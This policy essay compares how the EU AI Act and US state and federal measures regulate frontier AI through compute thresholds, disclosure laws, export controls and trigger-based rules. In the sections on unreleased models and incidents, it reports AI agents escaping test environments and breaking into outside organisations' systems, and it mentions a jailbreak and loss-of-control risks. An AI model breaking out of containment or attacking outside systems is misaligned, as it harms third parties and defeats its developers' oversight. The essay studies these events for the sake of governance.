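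ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. National governments had already begun to draft a provision on general-purpose AI, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for everyone who develops such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. In December the negotiators agreed on a new chapter with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, combining one part drafted before general-purpose models mattered much with another drafted in about a year in response to them.

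### How the Act identifies the most capable models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Companies can't easily check whether a model fits that description, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. But a model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even below 10^23.

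The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In 2024 only a handful of companies made such models, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training one cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, its benchmark results, the tools it can use and how many businesses and people use it.

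Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this. For a model with systemic risk, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four more duties: testing the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assessing and reducing its risks; reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

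A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line. Since developers reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. They can use the 6*ND* rule or this formula:

C = N · L · H · U

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is each chip's top speed and *U* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Suppose a company plans to run 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 60 days at 40% of top speed. The total is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission before training starts.

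The company can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

### What counts as training

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on which computing the developer has to count. The European Commission includes the computing used to generate private training data, even data that the developer discards. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. By the same logic, failed attempts in reinforcement learning should count. Tests of the finished model don't count, and neither do exploratory experiments that only teach the researchers something.

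The most important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Suppose a company trains a model with 900 billion parameters, using 10^26 FLOP, and has it generate 100 billion tokens of private training data for a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the data takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the small model on 10 trillion tokens in all takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The small model's official total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, because the large model's own training doesn't count. The small model may still have learned much of what makes the large one dangerous.

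The Commission also set a rule of thumb for when a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties. It does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute, and it wanted to treat small and large models equally. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

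A company could add 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training to a frontier model that took 10^26 and stay under the limit, although that much computing is three times the systemic-risk threshold for a new model. Useful modifications can also be cheap. Gibney reported in 2025 that DeepSeek spent roughly $6 million on its base model and about $294,000 on the training that turned it into R1. An outsider who did the same to someone else's model would have used around 5% of the original computing.

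### The threshold against each route

The threshold suits larger training runs best, but it gets cheaper to cross every year. If a euro buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, a run that cost €40 million in 2024 costs about €18 million in 2026. Companies that cross the threshold with an unremarkable model can ask to be released from the heavier duties, because the legal standard rises as the most advanced models improve.

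That moving standard can miss dangerous models that are no longer among the most advanced. Suppose a leading model of 2026 can help someone design a virus, and three years later better methods let a small company match it using less computing than the threshold. The new model would not match the most advanced models of 2029 either. The Commission could still designate it because of its impact, but impact would be easier to show for a popular product than for a model used mainly by a few dangerous people.

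For reasoning models, the threshold doesn't count the inference compute that users add later. The hybrid game-playing software that Zeng and colleagues built around GPT-5.6 Sol involved no training, so under the one-third rule it doesn't count as a modification of the model. A world model for robots, such as V-JEPA 2, falls outside the chapter on general-purpose models if it can't produce language or turn text into pictures. A brain emulation would probably stay below the threshold, but it could still count as an AI system because the Act's definition of that term doesn't mention training.

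The Act deals better with systems that keep learning. The Commission counts anything a developer does to its own model after the main training run begins, even after release, as work on the same model. The developer must therefore keep assessing the risks and adding up the computing used. A model with 300 billion parameters that started at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and trained on a billion new tokens every day would cross the threshold in about nine months. The legal basis for counting computing after release is a little uncertain, because the Act's preamble describes the total as computing used before deployment. The rule also does not cover stored notes or retraining by customers.

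### Why count compute at all?

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but defends using it because a single number combines the size of a model with the amount of training data, and companies can estimate it fairly easily. In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler added that a regulator can know the number before a model exists and can check it from outside the company. They wanted compute to serve as a first filter, and tests of the model to determine which precautions it needs. Capability tests can't replace the filter entirely because they require a trained model, which its developer may already be using.

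Wang and colleagues object that computing power is easy to define and measure but is a poor guide to most of the harms a model might do. They recommend regulating uses and effects, and relying on technical proxies sparingly. This is persuasive for hiring or lending, where the harm depends on how people use the model. It is less helpful when an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks another company, because the harm occurs before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

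Other critics would keep some form of threshold but change it. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. She proposed adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines several measures. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research, instead of individual models. Their approach would cover a powerful model that a company never releases, but not a small team that builds something dangerous around a freely available model.

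The Act leaves room for some of these ideas, since Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold, or add benchmarks, when that is necessary to keep up with the technology. But the official text of July 2026 still has the original figure, and under the 2025 guidelines the duty to notify depends on compute alone until the Commission adds another criterion. Compute is a defensible first filter, but the Commission has relied on it too heavily when the law already lets it use other criteria as well.

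### Postponed duties and new powers

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text, which changed several of the dates:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
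| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk uses and took effect on 27 July, six days before they would have begun. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Some basic questions are still open. In September the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) complained that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems did not settle where ordinary software ends and AI begins.

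The delay will have lasting effects because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The extra 16 months therefore give companies time to release more hiring and credit software under this exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also removed machinery, including many robots, from the direct scope of most high-risk duties and left it mainly to separate machinery law.

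The same amendment gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, more power over products whose maker also built the underlying model. The office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company obstructs it, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers give the office more access to information, but they don't let inspectors enter laboratories outside the EU, such as those in San Francisco.

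For models, the Commission can now demand information, run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model recalled from the market. It can fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market. This seems to be wrong, because the guidelines list recall among the Commission's powers, but he is right that a recall order achieves little if the model remains available on the internet.

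### Models still in the laboratory

The first test of these powers concerns unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

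Both companies have a serious defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. EU product law generally begins at the point of sale. This makes sense for a toaster, which can't start a fire in someone's home while it is still in the factory, but an AI agent with an internet connection can harm outsiders before anyone sells it.

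There are several ways around the exemption. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes an agent attacking a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for such cases. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The Commission could also rely on the duty to manage risks throughout a model's life, which it says begins with the main training run. If a company later sold the model in Europe, careless testing beforehand could breach that duty.

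The last argument looks the strongest, because it doesn't require treating a failed experiment as a sale. But it would not cover a model that the company never releases. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach doesn't give companies enough certainty. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover escaped agents.

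The same problem arises without any accident when a company uses a model only for its own work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. He tries to reconcile the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal deployment. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union", which would include a system for its own lawyers or personnel department. It leaves out experiments done before a system is put into service, and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development.

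The Act is hard to apply to an AI that does AI research. Its developer could call the work science, but the purpose is usually to build a better product. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model also counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others. Building the next version of a chatbot might qualify. The words "in the Union" are still a problem, because the leading American companies do much of their research in the United States. California's law avoids part of this dispute by expressly naming internal use.

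University researchers have the opposite complaint. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their models alongside their papers, as their field expects, may take on duties written for large companies. The exemption may therefore cover a large company that keeps its work secret but not a doctoral student who shares hers. Legislators could fix both problems by basing the exemption on what a model can do and how well its developer contains it, rather than on whether it is published or sold.

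### What the early start gained

The early start gave the Commission legal powers that it could not have improvised in 2026. According to The Next Web, it had asked Anthropic for access to the Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a company just for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation. The EU was already negotiating a bill when ChatGPT was released, and rules for general-purpose models still took another 44 months to become enforceable. If the EU had started only after the escapes of July 2026, the same pace would have produced enforceable rules in March 2030.

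The Act also created a small institution with some expertise. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies. The expert panel held a special meeting in October on escaped models and recursive self-improvement, so the Commission is at least asking about routes that its threshold would miss.

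Critics can fairly reply that nearly all of these gains come from the chapter the negotiators added late. The high-risk duties, which the Commission wrote first and in the most detail, will begin more than six and a half years after it proposed them, if the new dates hold. Companies spent money preparing for a deadline that the EU postponed in the final week. Defenders can answer that postponing a rule is better than enforcing one that nobody knows how to follow, and that Collingridge favoured governance that adapts. Both points have some force. The Act's history is good evidence for starting early on information and institutions, but not for writing detailed duties before the standards exist.

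The legislators changed the dates but not the compute threshold or the research exemption, the two provisions that new technology has strained most. Leaving the exemption alone was understandable, because they signed the Omnibus on 8 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The threshold is easier to change. The Commission can amend it without a new law unless the Parliament or the national governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. Changing the exemption requires a new law. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, so a proposal made in January 2027 could take effect around September, well into the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers.

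## The United States: waiting, then acting quickly

While the European Union drafted and revised its AI Act, Congress passed no comparable law. The United States is therefore the nearest thing to a test of waiting to regulate, though an imperfect one, because some states passed their own AI laws.

California almost acted early. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill also covered outsiders who spent $10 million or more modifying such a model. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to turn the model off, according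 to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### The 2024 veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought a rule that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving, and he noted that a federal institute was already preparing guidance.

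His point about small models is sound, since distillation and better algorithms can give dangerous abilities to models below any fixed threshold. But this is a reason to add rules for small models while keeping the rules for large ones. So far, the alarming abilities have also appeared first at the leading companies. Claude Mythos, the model that changed American policy in 2026, came from Anthropic, the kind of developer that SB 1047 would have covered.

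State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", because Congress was paralysed on technology, Legal Dive reported.

### SB 53 and its copies

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold he had criticised but changed the rules for models above it. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", and a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

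A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what precautions it takes and how it protects the weights from theft. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give the state some information about AI that does AI research, which a rule that applied only at release would not cover.

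The law doesn't set a safety standard. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large company breaks its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

The revenue test has a gap that matters for the less familiar routes. A laboratory that has raised a billion dollars from investors but has no revenue does not count as a large developer, however much computing it uses. It still has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

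SB 53 does include a way to keep up with the technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. But only the legislature can make the changes, and the annual review doesn't extend to the definition of a reportable incident.

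New York's RAISE Act started out tougher. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had signed on condition that the legislature amend it. The final version, from March 2026, adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The revenue test created the same gap for well-funded companies without sales. But New York can correct part of its law without passing another one, because a new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting duties by regulation, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE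 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market. All three laws use 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, and all require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at immediate risk. They differ in other ways:

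| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting other serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | none | renewed every two years | renewed every year |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

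The Illinois audit is the most important addition. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. Auditors see the full versions of documents that the public gets in redacted form. But they check whether the company has followed the law, which mostly requires disclosure, so a company could pass with a dangerous model that it had described honestly. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that qualified auditors will be scarce at first, because accounting firms may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The expected shortage is a decent argument for the long delay before audits begin.

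### Attempts to block state laws

The states did this despite federal resistance. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Polk mentioned possible lawsuits against states, and Government Technology reported that states could lose federal broadband money.

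An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one didn't stop New York or Illinois from enacting new ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 seven months later.

The case for a single national rule is that companies shouldn't have to satisfy fifty different ones. California evidently shares this concern, since SB 53 bars its cities and counties from writing competing rules. But the state laws have been similar so far, because states have copied one another closely. Latham & Watkins expects a company that complies in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois. The laws also let companies meet the incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state accepts. Davis Polk could find no such standard when New York finished its law, so blocking the state laws then would have removed the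 disclosure duties without replacing them.

### The argument for disclosure first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for this sequence in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which applies the Collingridge dilemma to 2023 and 2024. Anthropic suspected then that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or act on its own in dangerous ways, but it didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the most serious risks.

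He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes its list of requirements in advance, he thinks the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest dangers are missing from the list. Laws are harder to rewrite than company policies, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead, expecting them to produce evidence that would later let legislators write precise rules.

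Amodei thinks that time has come, because Mythos proved that AI can seriously threaten computer security, and biological risks may soon follow. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. AI models above a compute threshold would have to undergo independent tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

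The 95% is a company's illustration about its own paperwork, so it deserves little weight. The point behind it is plausible, and Europe's experience with its high-risk duties supports it. But it is an argument against rigid lists, which a law doesn't have to contain. A legislature could have named the dangers in 2024 and left the tests to an agency that could revise them. Disclosure laws also had little time to serve the purpose he set for them. SB 53 had been in force for about three months when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, so most of the evidence that changed people's minds came from a company's voluntary disclosure.

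### Too late, too convenient, or too slow for China

Critics of waiting first say binding rules will now arrive too late. Amodei partly agrees, because he worries that even the recent steps are at least a year behind the technology. The first Illinois audits will begin in 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to outdo the best human AI researchers before then.

Over the summer, AI agents from leading companies escaped their developers' control and broke into outside systems. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reports, power to investigate, and more visibility into internal use. California already required reports, but it defines a critical incident narrowly. If an agent steals data from another company without injuring anyone, the developer must report it only if it fits a clause about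 catastrophic harm or one about models that deceive their developers. Neither clearly applies to an ordinary break-in. Legislators based the definition on the incidents they could imagine in 2025, a mistake that Amodei, who supported the law, had warned about.

Another complaint is that regulation protects the leading companies. Anthropic promises substantial money to promote its proposals, and a company with its own testing staff would find compulsory tests much easier than a newcomer would. The state laws largely avoid this problem because their heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Amodei's essay mentions only a compute threshold, which would spare small firms until they tried to catch up with the leaders, when competition matters most. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also fears that later administrations would use any federal choke point as a political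 tool. It prefers voluntary tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024. The fear of political misuse is reasonable, but the lack of a law did little to prevent it.

The third reply is about China. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an AI order because he didn't want to "get in the way of" the American lead, according to Newsday. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes an administration that still opposes excessive regulation. Epoch's capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 30-day delay for review equals a little over one point of progress, and delays needn't accumulate from one model to the next if research continues during the review. Because Chinese models are some months behind, a short, predictable review would leave most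 of the American lead intact. A sudden ban does more damage, because foreign customers who lose a service overnight have good reason to choose a Chinese model that they can run themselves.

### June 2026

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Its opening praises his administration for removing restraints on AI developers (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order's main provision directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Officials would use benchmarks to decide which models posed heightened cybersecurity risks (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026), and the benchmarking is classified (AGORA, summary in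 *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*).

The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the order could hardly have imposed one, because it invoked no statute authorising one, and courts would quickly have blocked a licensing requirement without that authority.

Within ten days the government turned to another legal tool, export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from leaving the country. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign persons, according to the America First Policy Institute. Fable was the public version, with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users and restored them on 1 July.

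Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". The government apparently acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, and didn't rely on any formal test or agreed threshold. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was responding to a danger or punishing a company it disliked. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

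Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government, which had asked for a limited launch. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

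### A licence in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together created a licence, although no single step did. After 12 June, any company that received a request from the government knew what could happen if it refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had taken a similar view, describing the June order as involuntary preapproval from the start. Nobody can prove why OpenAI agreed, and it may have wanted good relations in any case. Still, a company that delays its main product because officials asked, and launches it when they approve, is in much the same position as one that needs a permit.

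The administration finished its framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents. During the 30-day review, a company would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. These rules would restrict companies' own research, because they often use a new model for that work before they sell it. Companies not invited to the briefings didn't know what the framework required, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

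Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that companies choose to submit and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. A Chinese company can therefore publish the weights of a comparable model without review.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, found that basic matters were still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a company can still share a model with a foreign government. The last question could matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the text. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information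 about the framework, The Information reported.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is also voluntary. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, such an agreement works best when each company can quickly see whether the others have stopped, so the accord's value will depend on whether its members can check on one another.

By August, members of Congress had introduced at least two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner describes as early attempts to address some of these issues. In early December, Congress was considering stricter limits on chip exports as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Those limits would affect who can train large models abroad, but they wouldn't determine when the government may stop an American company from releasing one.

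### What waiting gained and cost

By waiting, legislators learned which danger would come first. They had to guess in 2024, but by mid-2026 they knew it was hacking. The federal framework tests directly for hacking ability, which suits an uncertain technical route better than the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In principle, it could catch a dangerous hybrid or a small model that learned from a large one. This is close to what Newsom had asked for. But the benchmarks are classified, so outside researchers can't say whether they measure the right things. The benchmarks also cover far less than the four dangers on Amodei's list.

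The drawback was that the government used export law rather than a statute with published criteria. Under such a statute, Anthropic could have known which test result would take its model off the market and argued its case under rules written for the purpose, and customers would have had some warning. Export law instead made nationality the deciding factor, although an American criminal can misuse a hacking tool just as well as a foreign one. The government acted in time to withdraw a model, unlike in the invented example about timing, where the rule came too late to achieve anything. But it used a power meant for something else and gave no public account of how it would use that power again.

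Waiting doesn't explain all of this. The administration could have published its framework in August but chose to keep it secret. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that withdrawing Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, provided the government discloses them and courts can review them.

Legislators could have written those conditions in 2024. They would have needed to decide which official may halt a release, for how long, and how a company can appeal. Those decisions don't depend on whether the danger comes from a larger model, a better algorithm or a copied brain. They also had enough time, since California took less than nine months to turn SB 53 from a proposal into a law.

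## Proposals for rules that begin at a warning sign

Legislators can also agree on a rule now and let it take effect only when a stated event, the *trigger*, occurs. The trigger might be a test score, an accident or the start of a very large training run. Companies have little to do beyond reporting until it occurs, when their new duties begin without another vote. This means nobody has to design a rule during an emergency. The American government had to do so in June 2026, when it turned to export controls.

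### The parts of a trigger

A rule that begins at a warning sign has to specify what to measure, who measures it, what result triggers the rule, what companies must then do, and when they can stop. For example, a government laboratory could test how well each new frontier model breaks into a simulated company network. If a model succeeded in at least half of its attempts, its developer would have to release it only to software makers and power companies for the first 60 days, so that they could repair their own systems. The laboratory could extend this period if it found that the repairs needed more time.

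A mistake in any part can spoil the rule. A developer that ran the test itself could give the model too few tools, and a duty with no end could outlive the danger. The level is probably the hardest part to get right, because AI keeps improving while officials test, decide and act. If an ability doubles every *d* months and their work takes *m* months, then

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−m/d)

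Suppose that models become dangerous when they can finish tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours (an invented figure), and that safeguards take eight months to put in place. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, the trigger should be set at 72 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it should be set at 34 hours. A legislator who wants a safe margin, in case true horizons are 2.3 times as long as measured ones, would lower it to 15 hours, which the leading models passed during 2026. If the safeguards took two months instead of eight, the 34-hour trigger could rise to 109 hours.

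### What to measure

Each kind of trigger suits some routes to AGI better than others:

| Route | Training compute | Tested capability | Automated share of AI research | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | yes, before training | yes | no | after harm |
| Reasoning models | in part | if testers spend enough | no | after harm |
| AI that does AI research | poorly | if testers see internal models | yes | after an escape |
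| World models | often not | if tests include physical tasks | no | robot accidents |
| Learning after release | poorly | if testers repeat the tests | no | often the first sign |
| Hybrids with symbolic search | no | if testers use the full software | no | after harm |
| Copied brains | no | yes | no | after harm |

Rules triggered by tested capability cover the most routes because they apply however a system acquired an ability. But testing requires a finished model, so there is still a case for Heim and Koessler's combination, which uses compute as an early filter and tests to determine the duties.

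A trigger based on automated research would come closest to the danger that worries AI companies most, but it is hard to write. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June that would require a report on any internal model that "when unprompted" has shown that it can materially speed up AI research. Companies normally ask their models to do research, so a court that read those two words literally might exempt nearly all of it. A trigger based on the percentage of research that is automated would be easy to manipulate, because a company could keep a person in every approval step who never rejects anything. The share of computing used for AI-designed experiments, which Fist and colleagues suggest that companies disclose, would be somewhat harder to fake.

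Incidents are the most persuasive evidence. After AI agents broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026, the sponsors of state AI laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But a rule triggered by an incident works only if somebody notices the incident and is required to report it. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face. Such a rule also depends on people surviving the first incident and being able to repair the damage.

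### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, AI company staff published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

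The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter feared that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, so society might need a way to gain time. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes them as also writing that competition puts pressure on every company and country. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by carrying on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped.

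OpenAI, Anthropic and Mowshowitz all endorsed the letter. It was easier to agree on because it names no measurement, level or duty. Fist and colleagues complain that it gives no specific justification for its claims and could lead to many different policies. Their criticism is fair, but the letter is still useful evidence because its signatories see unreleased models that outsiders can't. They also work for the leading companies, which would lose less from a shared slowdown than rivals trying to catch up.

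### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

Fist and colleagues published their answer nine days later. They define pacing as a conditional policy. The government works out which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and sets thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it reasons to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, improving safety or strengthening society's defences. Progress under such a policy might still be much faster than it is today.

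They offer several possible thresholds as illustrations, without endorsing any:

- AI models improve by more than a set amount from one version to the next, on tests that they have not yet mastered.
- An AI develops an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, such as RSA.
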